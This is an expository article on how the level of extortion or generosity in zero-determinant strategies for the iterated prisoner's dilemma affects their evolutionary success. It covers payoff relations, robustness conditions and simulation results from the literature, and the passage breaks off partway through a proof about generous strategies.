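# How the level of extortion or generosity affects the evolution of zero-determinant strategies

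## The repeated game and the two settings of a zero-determinant strategy

A zero-determinant strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that lets one player fix a linear relation between both players' average payoffs. The other player's choices only determine where on that line the payoffs fall. Press and Dyson (2012) described the whole class in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Two numbers define the line. The baseline is the payoff at which both players do equally well, and the slope sets how unequally they share gains above it or losses below it. An extortioner sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual defection and keeps most of the gains, while a generous player sets it at the payoff for mutual cooperation and bears most of the losses.

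Evolutionary game theorists study how such strategies fare in a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. In much of this work, extortion survives best when it is severe, while generosity does best when it is slight. How widely this pattern holds depends on population size, who plays whom, and whether the opponents learn.

### The prisoner's dilemma, repeated

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. A lone defector earns T and leaves the cooperator with S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Authors usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

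The donation game is the version with the simplest algebra. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Most of the examples below use b = 3 and c = 1, so a lone defector earns 3, mutual cooperators earn 2 each, mutual defectors earn nothing and a lone cooperator loses 1.

In the standard repeated game, the same two players meet for infinitely many rounds, and each player's payoff is the average per round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round: p_R after mutual cooperation, p_S after cooperating against a defector, p_T after defecting against a cooperator, and p_P after mutual defection. In that order, always cooperate (AllC) is (1, 1, 1, 1) and always defect (AllD) is (0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move,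 is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, is (1, 0, 0, 1). Reactive strategies respond only to the co-player's last move, so they need just two probabilities of cooperating, p after the co-player cooperates and q after the co-player defects.

Considering only strategies that remember one round is less restrictive than it may seem. Press and Dyson proved that a memory-one player scores the same against a long-memory opponent as against some memory-one opponent, so a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage. In a population, however, long-memory players also play each other, and their payoffs in those games may well depend on their memory. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) show in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that their own results still hold, because their proofs require only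 that these payoffs average no more than R, which is true whenever 2R > T + S.

### Why the line holds

The relation that a zero-determinant player enforces is

co-player's payoff − l = s × (own payoff − l),

where l is the baseline and s the slope. Press and Dyson derived it by writing the payoffs as ratios of determinants and choosing a strategy that makes one determinant vanish, which is where the name comes from. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, give a proof in an appendix that needs little more than addition.

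Let u be the zero-determinant player's payoff in a given round and v the co-player's. Define the gap in that round as

gap = s·u − v + (1 − s)·l.

The gap is zero exactly when u and v satisfy the relation. In a single round it will usually not be zero, because single rounds pay only T, R, P or S. What the player can do is tie the gap to their own behaviour, by choosing the four probabilities so that

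p_R − 1 = φ[sR − R + (1 − s)l]

p_S − 1 = φ[sS − T + (1 − s)l]

p_T = φ[sT − S + (1 − s)l]

p_P = φ[sP − P + (1 − s)l]

for some positive number φ. Each right-hand side is φ times the gap in that outcome. Each left-hand side is the change in the player's probability of cooperating from this round to the next. After R or S the player has just cooperated, so the probability moves from 1 to p_R or p_S; after T or P it moves up from 0.

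Let x(n) be the overall probability that the player cooperates in round n. Averaging the four equations over the possible outcomes of round n gives x(n + 1) − x(n) = φ × (expected gap in round n). Summing this over rounds 0 to N − 1 gives x(N) − x(0) = φ × (sum of the expected gaps), because the intermediate terms on the left cancel. The left side is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1 in size. The sum of the expected gaps is therefore at most 1/φ in size, and their average is at most 1/(φN), which shrinks to zero as N grows. The co-player's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but these bounds don't depend on it because the equations hold for every outcome.

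With l = 0, s = 1/2 and φ = 2/7 in the example game, the gap after mutual cooperation is 1 − 2 = −1, so p_R = 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. When the player cooperates against a defector, the gap is −0.5 − 3 = −3.5, so p_S = 0. The remaining equations give p_T = 5/7 and p_P = 0. This player's cumulative gap cannot exceed 3.5 payoff units in expectation, so after a thousand rounds the average is within 0.0035 of the line.

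The textbook statement of the relation assumes that the long-run average payoffs exist, but an opponent can prevent that. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives the example of a co-player who faces tit-for-tat and alternates between cooperating and defecting in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The running share of cooperative rounds keeps swinging between about three quarters and one quarter. In the example game, both players' running averages swing with it, between roughly 1.5 and 0.5, so neither has a long-run payoff to which a relation could apply. Ueda proves that the cumulative gap still stays within a fixed bound, so the average gap goes to zero whether or not the separate averages converge. For tit-for-tat in the example game, the bound is b + c = 4, the difference that one unreturned defection makes. The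 limitation therefore concerns the usual wording more than the control itself, which is slightly stronger than the literature had stated.

Games that can end are a more serious restriction. In these games the opening move still affects the players' average payoffs, and future rounds must matter enough for the player's responses to be effective. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that the main kinds of zero-determinant strategy exist only when the probability of a further round is above a threshold. Evolutionary results based on the infinite game assume that this condition holds.

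### The map of baselines and slopes

When both players use the same zero-determinant strategy, each earns the baseline payoff, which follows from setting the two payoffs equal in the relation. If their strategies have different lines, the players earn the payoffs at the point where the lines cross. Lines with the same baseline cross at that baseline, even if their slopes differ. In the example game, when an extortioner with slope 1/2 meets a generous player with slope 1/2, the extortioner earns 4/3 and the generous player earns 2/3.

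Only some pairs of settings are possible, because p_R, p_S, p_T and p_P must be probabilities. For slopes below 1, keeping p_R at or below 1 requires l ≤ R, and keeping p_P at or above 0 requires l ≥ P. A player can therefore set the baseline anywhere from the mutual defection payoff P to the mutual cooperation payoff R. The slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and some negative slopes are also possible. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) calls a pair (l, s) "enforceable" if some positive φ gives a valid strategy.

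Usually many values of φ work, and each gives a different strategy for the same line. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor, since it affects how quickly payoffs settle but not the final relation between them. The bound 1/(φN) is larger when φ is small, because the player then changes behaviour only slowly in response to the gap. At φ = 0 the player repeats their first move for ever and enforces no relation.

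*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) plots the familiar strategies by baseline and slope. Here are their positions in the example game, with the reactive strategy that enforces each line.

| Strategy | Baseline l | Slope s | Cooperates after cooperation (p) | Cooperates after defection (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2 | −1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| AllD | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
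| Tit-for-tat | any | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equalizer holding the co-player at 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 1/2 | 5/7 | 0 |
| Generous player | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/7 |

AllC and AllD have negative slopes because they ignore the co-player. An opponent who defects against AllC, for example, raises its own payoff and lowers the AllC player's. Both are zero-determinant strategies in the donation game, but not necessarily in a general prisoner's dilemma, although they still enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Ichinose and Masuda proved that only zero-determinant and unconditional strategies do this.

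Equalizers have slope 0, so the co-player's payoff equals l whatever the co-player does. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund discovered them in 1997, fifteen years before the rest of the class was discovered. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022) show in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* that equalizers form a flat sheet in the space of all zero-determinant strategies, separating those with positive slopes from those with negative slopes.

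Extortionate and generous strategies lie on opposite edges of the region with positive slope. On the extortionate edge, l = P. An extortioner's payoff never drops below P, so the relation ensures that the extortioner earns at least as much as the co-player. On the generous edge, where l = R, neither payoff can exceed R, and the generous player earns at most as much as the co-player. Both edges reach tit-for-tat at s = 1, where the two payoffs are equal whatever the baseline. As s decreases from 1, an extortioner becomes more severe and a generous player more generous, until each edge ends in an equalizer at s = 0.

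Win-stay lose-shift has no place on this map. Against it, different opponents produce payoff pairs that spread over a two-dimensional area.

### One quantity, several letters

The two papers that started most of this literature define χ in opposite ways. Press and Dyson's χ, the extortion factor, is the extortioner's surplus divided by the co-player's, so a larger χ means harsher extortion. Stewart and Plotkin's χ is the inverse of that ratio, which is the slope, so a larger χ means milder extortion or more limited generosity. For groups of n players, Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, use w for the ratio between the player's own surplus and the sum of everyone else's. The slope in a group relates the player's payoff to the average of the others' payoffs, so converting between w and the slope involves a factor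 of n − 1.

| Source | Level | In terms of the slope s | Value when s = 0.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and Dyson | χ | 1/s | 2 | P |
| Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund | χ | 1/s | 2 | P or R |
| Stewart and Plotkin | χ | s | 0.5 | κ |
| Chen, Wang and Fu | χ | 1/s | 2 | O |
| Chen, Wu and Wang | w | 1/((n − 1)s) | 2/(n − 1) | l |

Two smaller differences in notation can cause mistakes when comparing formulas across papers. The scale of φ changes with the definition of χ. Stewart and Plotkin also put the opponent's move first in their subscripts, so their p_cd is the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and the player defected, which is p_T here.

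### An extortioner and a generous player in numbers

Reactive strategies make the effect of the slope easy to see. In the donation game a reactive extortioner with factor χ = 1/s never cooperates after a defection and cooperates after a cooperation with probability

p = (b + χc)/(c + χb).

The reactive generous player always cooperates after a cooperation and forgives a defection with probability

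q = (b − c)(1 − s)/(b + sc).

Both follow from the four equations above with φ = 1/(b + sc), the largest value that keeps every probability between 0 and 1 on these two edges. These versions therefore respond most strongly to a departure from the line.

Against AllD an extortioner soon stops cooperating, and both earn 0. Against AllC the extortioner receives b every round and pays c in a fraction p of them. The payoffs come to χ(b² − c²)/(χb + c) for the extortioner and (b² − c²)/(χb + c) for the cooperator. For the generous player the easy opponent is AllC, with 2 for each side. Against AllD the generous player loses cq per round and the defector gains bq. In the example game:

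| Slope s | Extortioner's p | Extortioner and AllC earn | Generous player's q | Generous player and AllD earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.05 and 1.85 | 0.05 | −0.05 and 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.29 and 1.14 | 0.29 | −0.29 and 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.58 and 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.58 and 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 and 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 and 2.00 |

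At every slope, p and q add up to 1, so an extortioner withholds cooperation from a cooperator as often as a generous player with the same slope cooperates with a defector.

Going from tit-for-tat to the limit of extortion raises the extortioner's payoff against a full cooperator from 2 to 2.67 and lowers the cooperator's from 2 to 0. Most of the cooperator's loss is not transferred to the extortioner, who gets ahead by withholding benefits worth three times their cost. Press and Dyson also noted that as χ grows without bound, the co-player's best payoff falls to P, which removes the incentive to cooperate. Their example uses the conventional payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An extortioner with χ = 3 then earns about 3.73 against a full cooperator, who earns about 1.91. The players' surpluses over P are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3.

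The payoffs of each strategy against itself matter at least as much as anything in the table. Two extortioners each earn 0, whatever their extortion factors, while two generous players each earn 2.

### From two players to a population

Press found these strategies by accident, as he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge. He was searching by computer for stable strategies, and his program kept crashing. The crashes all lay on one plane in the space of strategies. The program assumed that a player's strategy affects that player's own score, which is false on that plane. He showed the result to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

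The "evolutionary opponent" of their title is a single player who keeps adjusting their strategy to raise their own score, without considering that the other side might have a strategy too. Against a fixed extortioner, such a player does best by cooperating fully. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected in the same exchange that this player adapts but does not evolve, since evolution needs a population. A strategy that succeeds in a population becomes common and then mostly meets copies of itself, and extortioners earn nothing against each other.

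In a commentary published alongside the original paper, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin asked whether such strategies could "naturally arise by mutation, invade, and remain dominant in evolving populations". They also ran a tournament in which a generous zero-determinant strategy had a high total score but won few of its matches, while an extortionate one won many matches but had a low total score. Dyson concluded that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution. That inference holds only if evolution favors players who beat their current opponent. In the models that followed, evolution favors players with a high average payoff across everyone they meet, and the two criteria coincide only in a population of two.

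The standard model of this kind is an imitation process. A population has N members, each with a fixed strategy, and everyone plays everyone else. At each step two members come up at random, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[σ(first player's average payoff − second player's average payoff)]).

The number σ is the strength of selection. At σ = 0, payoffs are irrelevant and a player copies the other half the time. At σ = 1, a player copies someone who earns one unit more about 73 per cent of the time. Occasionally a member mutates, switching at random to a new strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next mutation, and evolution becomes a sequence of populations in which everybody plays the same strategy.

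The baseline for judging a mutant is a neutral mutant, whose strategy makes no difference to anyone's payoff. The whole population eventually descends from one of its N current members, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours replacement when a mutant's probability of taking over is above 1/N. A resident strategy is evolutionary robust against a mutant if that probability is 1/N or less.

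Unlike replacement, invasion depends only on how a single mutant fares at the start. Here s_xy denotes the payoff of X against Y, while s without subscripts is still the slope. A single mutant X among residents Y plays only against residents and earns s_xy. Each resident earns the average of one game against the mutant and N − 2 games against other residents. Selection favours invasion if the mutant earns more than a resident. The mutant's payoff against its own kind, s_xx, does not affect invasion because there is no second mutant.

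Replacement depends on every stage from one mutant to N − 1. When selection is weak, one can take the mutants' lead in average payoff at each stage i, weight it by N − i, and add. The earlier stages count for more. If the sum is positive, the chance of takeover exceeds 1/N. Working out the sum gives the condition that Stewart and Plotkin use throughout: a resident Y is robust against a mutant X if and only if

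(2N − 1) × s_xy + (N − 2) × s_xx ≤ 2(N − 2) × s_yy + (N + 1) × s_yx.

In a large population, this is roughly the same as asking whether the mutants would earn more than the residents when they make up a third of the population. This result assumes weak selection. For strong selection, one has to compute the full takeover probability, and the answer can change.

A mutant can fail to invade and still be favoured to take over. Suppose a population of 100 plays AllD, and one member becomes a generous player with slope 0.9. The mutant earns −0.05 while the residents average slightly above zero, so selection initially works against it. But two generous players each earn 2 against each other. The left side of the condition is about 186 and the right side about 16, so AllD is not robust. With slope 0.1, the mutant gives away far more to each defector. The two sides are then about 80 and 176, so AllD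 is robust.

Extortioners, by contrast, can be open to invasion by AllC and yet robust against replacement by it. In a population of 100 extortioners with χ = 10, an AllC mutant earns 0.26 while the residents average 0.03, so it invades easily. As cooperators spread, however, they also raise the extortioners' payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that extortioners and unconditional cooperators coexist stably in the proportion c(χ − 1) to b + c, here 9 to 4, so the cooperators stop spreading at about 31 per cent. The two sides of the condition come to 247 and 261, so the extortioners are robust. At χ = 2, the cooperators spread until they reach 80 per cent. The two sides become 423 and 231, and selection favours the replacement of the extortioners by cooperators.

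## How much protection stronger extortion gives

Extortioners earn nothing from one another, so in a population of extortioners all payoffs come from interactions with mutants. The extortion factor χ determines how the residents and mutants share these payoffs. A high χ protects the residents well against some mutants but not at all against others.

### When a lone mutant falls behind

In the donation game an extortioner's baseline is 0. Suppose that a lone mutant earns m per round against an extortioner, who then earns χm from the same game. Neither payoff can be negative, because they have the same sign and every act of cooperation adds b − c to their sum. The mutant plays only extortioners, so m is also its average payoff. Each resident meets the mutant in one of its N − 1 games and earns nothing in the others, which gives an average of χm/(N − 1). If m is above zero, the mutant earns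 less than the residents when

χ > N − 1.

Since m cancels out, the threshold is the same for every mutant against which the extortioners earn anything, whatever its strategy and however long its memory. The same argument holds for other prisoner's dilemma payoffs if they are measured as surpluses over P. In terms of the slope, the condition is s < 1/(N − 1).

The last two columns below show how an extortioner with χ = 10 fares against a lone AllC mutant in the example game.

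| Population N | Factor needed | Slope needed | AllC mutant earns | Residents average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 4 | below 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 10 | above 9 | below 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 100 | above 99 | below 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Stronger extortion protects mainly by lowering the mutant's payoff and adds little to the extortioner's own. In a large population, passing the threshold gives very little protection. No extortioner in the example game can earn more than 8/3 per round, which averages 0.027 over 99 games. At selection strength 1, a player comparing two payoffs that differ by 0.027 prefers the higher one 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

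### Tit-for-tat gets in at every level

The threshold doesn't apply to a mutant that earns no less than the residents, such as tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat keeps both players' payoffs equal, and against an extortioner they can be equal only if both are zero. A lone tit-for-tat player therefore earns exactly what the residents earn, and the number of tit-for-tat players rises or falls by chance.

Once there are two tit-for-tat players, they also meet each other. They each earn b − c if both start by cooperating and neither makes a mistake. Hilbe and colleagues use half that value, or 1 in the example game, which is the long-run average if players make occasional mistakes. With i tit-for-tat players present, each averages (i − 1)/(N − 1), and the extortioners still earn nothing. The tit-for-tat mutants therefore never earn less than the extortioners, and they earn more once there are at least two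 of them. This makes their chance of taking over greater than 1/N in any population of three or more, at any positive strength of selection.

No extortion factor χ makes an extortionate strategy evolutionary robust once the population size N exceeds 2. With N = 2, every extortioner is robust, because a mutant never meets its own kind before it has taken over and an extortioner never earns less than its opponent. At selection strength 1, whatever the value of χ, tit-for-tat takes over from extortioners 38 per cent of the time in a population of three, compared with 33 per cent for a neutral mutant. In a population of 100, it takes over 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant.

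Stewart and Plotkin reach the same conclusion for weak selection, using generous strategies as the mutants that replace resident extortioners. AllD mutants and other extortioners also give the residents a payoff of zero, but they get zero among themselves too, so they take over with probability exactly 1/N.

### How far the mutant gives in

For mutants that do pay, the weak-selection condition for robustness becomes

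s_xx(N − 2) + m(2N − 1) ≤ χm(N + 1),

where s_xx is what two mutants earn from each other. In a large population this is roughly s_xx + 2m ≤ χm. The extortioner's take from a mutant has to exceed what mutants earn together, with a margin of twice the mutant's payoff.

An extortionate strategy can stop AllC from taking over a large population if χ ≥ 3 + 2b/c, which means χ ≥ 9 in the example game. When N = 100, the threshold is about 8.1. Stopping AllC from invading at that size requires a much higher χ, above 99.

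Win-stay lose-shift cooperates with a reactive extortioner only part of the time. After both players defect, win-stay lose-shift cooperates and the extortioner defects. In the next round, win-stay lose-shift defects, while the extortioner cooperates with probability p in response to the earlier cooperation. The cycle restarts once both have defected again. At χ = 2, win-stay lose-shift cooperates in 7 rounds out of 19 and earns 0.42, while the extortioner earns 0.84. The extortioner can earn at most 8/7, or about 1.14, however high χ is, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn 2 each. Under weak selection, extortioners in the example game can resist a win-stay lose-shift mutant only in populations of five or fewer, and with five players they need an extortion factor of at least 17.

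Hilbe and colleagues also found that win-stay lose-shift always earns more than extortioners when the population size exceeds 1 + χ. This is the same threshold as for a lone mutant, and it also suffices at every later stage because each additional win-stay lose-shift player widens the strategy's lead over extortioners. AllC's lead, by contrast, shrinks as AllC mutants spread.

The same authors show that a small population can reverse the ranking. When χ = 100, a win-stay lose-shift player earns 2.00 against another win-stay lose-shift player and 0.01 against an extortioner, while an extortioner earns 1.13 and 0 against the same opponents. But among two win-stay lose-shift players and three extortioners, the extortioners average 0.57 and the win-stay lose-shift players 0.51, because each extortioner has two win-stay lose-shift opponents and each win-stay lose-shift player has only one. If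 a third win-stay lose-shift player replaces an extortioner, the win-stay lose-shift players average 1.01 and the extortioners 0.85.

The full takeover probability, which also applies when selection is not weak, is 1/(1 + E₁ + … + E_{N−1}). Here E_k is the exponential of −σ times the sum of the mutants' leads in average payoff at stages 1 to k. The results below are for one mutant among 99 extortioners in the example game, with σ = 1.

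| Mutant | χ = 2 | χ = 10 | χ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 67% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 35% | 13% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| AllD | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Stronger extortion almost eliminates the chance that unconditional cooperators will replace extortioners. It cuts the chance for win-stay lose-shift by four fifths, but the remaining chance is still seven times the 1 per cent chance of a neutral mutant.

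### Extortioners living off cooperators

When χ is below N − 1, cooperators can invade, but they can end up coexisting with the extortioners because each type earns more than the other when it is rare. Against a cooperator, an extortioner earns (b − c)c(χ − 1)/(χb + c) more than another cooperator would. Against an extortioner, a cooperator earns (b − c)(b + c)/(χb + c), while another extortioner would earn nothing. In a large population, both types earn the same at the stable ratio of c(χ − 1) extortioners to b + c cooperators. The table shows this shared payoff in the example game, along with what a single mutant of another kind would earn in the mixture.

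| χ | Extortioners' share | Everyone earns | AllD mutant | Win-stay lose-shift mutant | Tit-for-tat mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.83 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Stronger extortioners make up a larger share of the population, but payoffs in that population are much lower. At χ = 20, an extortioner gains more from each cooperator than at χ = 2, but so few cooperators remain that it earns only a quarter as much overall.

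AllD and win-stay lose-shift can both invade this mixture. A defector takes the full b from every cooperator, while an extortioner gives some of it back, so defectors earn more than extortioners as long as cooperators remain. In a large population, defectors eventually drive the cooperators out, and the remaining defectors and extortioners earn nothing. Stronger extortion slows this down, because the AllD mutant's payoff advantage falls from 0.57 at χ = 2 to 0.07 at χ = 20.

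Hilbe and colleagues write that tit-for-tat can invade the mixture too, but their payoff matrix rules this out. Tit-for-tat does as well as AllC against cooperators and worse against extortioners, from whom it gets nothing. The slip doesn't affect their broader finding that no Nash equilibrium among these five strategies includes extortioners. A Nash equilibrium is a mix of strategies against which no other strategy would earn more.

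### A way out of universal defection

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners affect what evolves even though they are easy to displace. They let AllD, win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-tat, AllC and an extortioner with χ = 2 compete in the example game, using the imitation process at selection strength 1 in populations of 2 to 100. They calculated how often each strategy appears in the long run when mutations are very rare, and simulated this for a mutation rate of 5 per cent.

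With only AllD and win-stay lose-shift available, defectors predominated at every population size. Adding the extortioner made win-stay lose-shift the most common strategy in sufficiently large populations. Adding tit-for-tat instead worked slightly better. Adding AllC as well barely changed the long-run frequencies, though extortioners gained slightly. Extortioners were never the most common strategy, and the paper describes them as catalysts for cooperation.

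Under the takeover formula, a win-stay lose-shift mutant in a population of 100 defectors has about a one in 16 million chance of taking over. It loses 0.5 to every defector it meets and does better than the defectors only once its strategy makes up about half the population. An extortioner with χ = 2 earns the same as a defector among defectors, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by drift alone. Win-stay lose-shift then replaces the extortioners 35 per cent of the time. It is therefore tens of thousands of times more likely to replace defectors by way of extortioners than directly.

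Selection helps tit-for-tat enter a population of defectors because tit-for-tat players earn something from one another. Tit-for-tat has a 7.4 per cent chance of replacing AllD, and win-stay lose-shift has a 7.4 per cent chance of replacing tit-for-tat. The product of these two chances is 0.55 per cent, compared with 0.35 per cent for the route through extortion, which fits the paper's finding that tit-for-tat is a slightly better catalyst.

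In a large population of defectors and extortioners, win-stay lose-shift can invade before extortioners take over completely. Extortioners must make up at least 54 per cent of the population at χ = 2, 82 per cent at χ = 10, and 98 per cent at χ = 100. Mild extortioners are therefore better catalysts for cooperation. Stronger extortion protects extortioners from cooperative mutants, but it also makes it harder for win-stay lose-shift to invade and lead the population to cooperation.

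The catalytic effect persisted when the model was changed to replace the whole population each generation. It also appeared in prisoner's dilemmas outside the donation game, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T between 3 and 5. In these games, AllD beats win-stay lose-shift when T is above 4 and no other strategy is present. Adding extortioners or tit-for-tat extends the range of T in which win-stay lose-shift is the most common strategy. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* describes a similar sequence for games in small groups, in which extortioners drift into a population of defectors and generous players then replace them.

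### When mutants can use any memory-one strategy

Five strategies are a narrow selection, so Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which a mutant could have any memory-one strategy. Each run began with everyone playing the same strategy, mutations were rare, and the computer drew each mutant's four probabilities at random. Each run tested ten million mutants at selection strength 100, where a strategy with a payoff lead of 0.05 wins 99 per cent of comparisons.

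The success of extortion was measured as the share of time the population's strategy lay within a distance of 0.1 of some extortionate strategy, divided by the volume of that region, which is the share expected without selection. A ratio above 1 means that selection favours extortion. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Press and Dyson used, the limit was about twenty.

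In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift took over. With more than twenty players, the population spent over 98 per cent of the time within a distance of 0.5 of win-stay lose-shift, a region that makes up about 2 per cent of the strategy space. Average payoffs therefore rose with population size, from close to the mutual defection payoff towards the mutual cooperation payoff of 2.

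The proposed explanation for the large difference between ten players and a hundred is that players never play themselves. In a small population, this removes a large part of the games that a resident would otherwise play against its own strategy, and extortioners earn nothing in those games. In a test of this idea, players met themselves with probability 1/N. Selection then no longer favoured extortion even in small populations, and win-stay lose-shift did well at every population size.

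In a population of ten, the lone-mutant threshold is 0.11, so extortioners with slopes below that have an advantage over any lone mutant that raises their payoff. In a population of 100, the threshold drops to 0.01, so far fewer extortionate strategies have this protection.

These simulations pool extortioners of every level, so they can't show whether the harsher ones lasted longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues started with a population that shared one strategy, introduced random memory-one mutants one at a time, and counted how many it took until one took over. Without selection, the average would be N, which serves as the neutral benchmark. They compared extortion factors of 1.1 and 5 in a two-player game with the same ratio of benefit to cost as the example game. The harsher extortioners withstood more mutants. As the population grew, however, extortioners became easier to replace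 relative to the neutral benchmark.

This is good evidence that severity helps, but the test probably overstates how much. Almost every randomly drawn strategy sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, which benefits the extortioner. The test therefore rarely includes mutants that give the extortioner nothing, against which severity is useless. If players tend to adopt simple rules such as tit-for-tat, severity would matter less than the test suggests.

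### Very large populations, and extortioners who know each other

The extortion factor χ needed to deter a lone mutant grows with the population size N, and in an infinite population no finite factor is enough. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reached this conclusion using the standard test of evolutionary stability, which compares a rare mutant's payoff against the residents with the residents' payoff against each other. Under Press and Dyson's payoffs, which they used, extortioners earn 1 from each other, while a full cooperator facing one earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). The cooperator earns 1.31 at χ = 10 and 1.03 at χ = 100, so its advantage shrinks as χ grows but never disappears at any finite χ. Extortioners can be stable only in the limit of infinite χ, and then only against opponents who earn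 no more than P among themselves.

Their numerical tests concern a different zero-determinant strategy, an equalizer that holds its co-player's payoff at 2. Against win-stay lose-shift it earns about 2.45, so it wins every match. It still loses the evolutionary contest, because two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each and two equalizers only 2. The first test used replicator equations, in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Win-stay lose-shift eliminated the equalizer from every starting point tested, including one in which equalizers made up 90 per cent of the population.

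A further simulation used 1,024 individual players. In each step a player made one move against each of eight others, and 0.1 per cent of the population was replaced, so two opponents typically played about 500 rounds before one of them was replaced. The outcome, averaged over 40 runs, was the same, so it doesn't depend on infinitely long games or an infinite population.

Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate, starting from a population of equalizers. The equalizers evolved into a forgiving, cooperative strategy called the general cooperator. This is surprising because the equalizer narrowly beats that strategy when there is no mutation. It earns 2.125 against general cooperators, who earn 2.11 from each other. Their explanation is that most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are no longer zero-determinant, so a population of equalizers keeps producing competitors that its members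 do badly against. The same should apply to extortioners, which also depend on a precise relation between their four probabilities, though the experiment did not include them.

All of these difficulties come from how zero-determinant players treat each other. Adami and Hintze therefore considered players who carry a visible tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag, and use their zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. If that strategy is the equalizer, tagged players earn 3 from each other and 0.75 from defectors, while defectors earn 2 from tagged players and 1 from each other. The tagged players win if they start as more than 20 per cent of the population.

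Tagged extortioners have even better prospects. They earn 1 from defectors, the same as defectors earn from each other, and 3 from one another. A single tagged extortioner among defectors is therefore neutral, and tagged extortioners have the advantage once there are at least two. Once established, they no longer need a high extortion factor for protection, because a mutant would have to match the 3 that residents earn from one another.

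Other strategies can also learn to recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze consider defectors that do this and cooperate with each other. Against them, tagged equalizers need a starting share of 69 per cent to win, and the same calculation gives 50 per cent for tagged extortioners. A mutant might also copy the tag and receive cooperation without returning it. For these reasons, Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

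Players with longer memories can recognise each other by their moves, without a tag. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) estimated how often each of 164 strategies, many with long memories, would take over from each of the others in populations of 2 to 14. The strategies that best resisted replacement used a handshake, a fixed sequence of opening moves that identifies their own kind. An extortioner reached the top 16 only in populations of two, where it took over 59 per cent of the time, compared with a neutral rate of 50 per cent.

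The handshake in two of these strategies emerged, without being designed, when the researchers trained simple programs to take over populations. One of these strategies opens with two cooperations and a defection, then cooperates with anyone who has done the same. It retaliates if the partner later defects, which gives it some defence against impostors. Recognition can also coexist with exploitation. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) concludes from strategies that evolved through selection that extorting weak opponents need not prevent cooperation among stronger ones.

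## Why the successful generous strategies are only mildly generous

Two generous players earn R from each other in every round, so they avoid the main weakness of extortioners. Their own weakness is that they also reward opponents who defect. Stewart and Plotkin worked out how much of this a population can afford. Under weak selection, a generous strategy is evolutionary robust against every possible mutant exactly when

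s ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

In a large population the bound is close to 1/2, so when an opponent holds back cooperation, a generous player's payoff can fall at most about twice as far below R as the opponent's.

### The proof

If a mutant earns R − d against a generous resident, the resident earns R − d/s, because the resident's strategy fixes the ratio between their shortfalls from R. Two residents playing each other earn R each, and two mutants earn R − e each.

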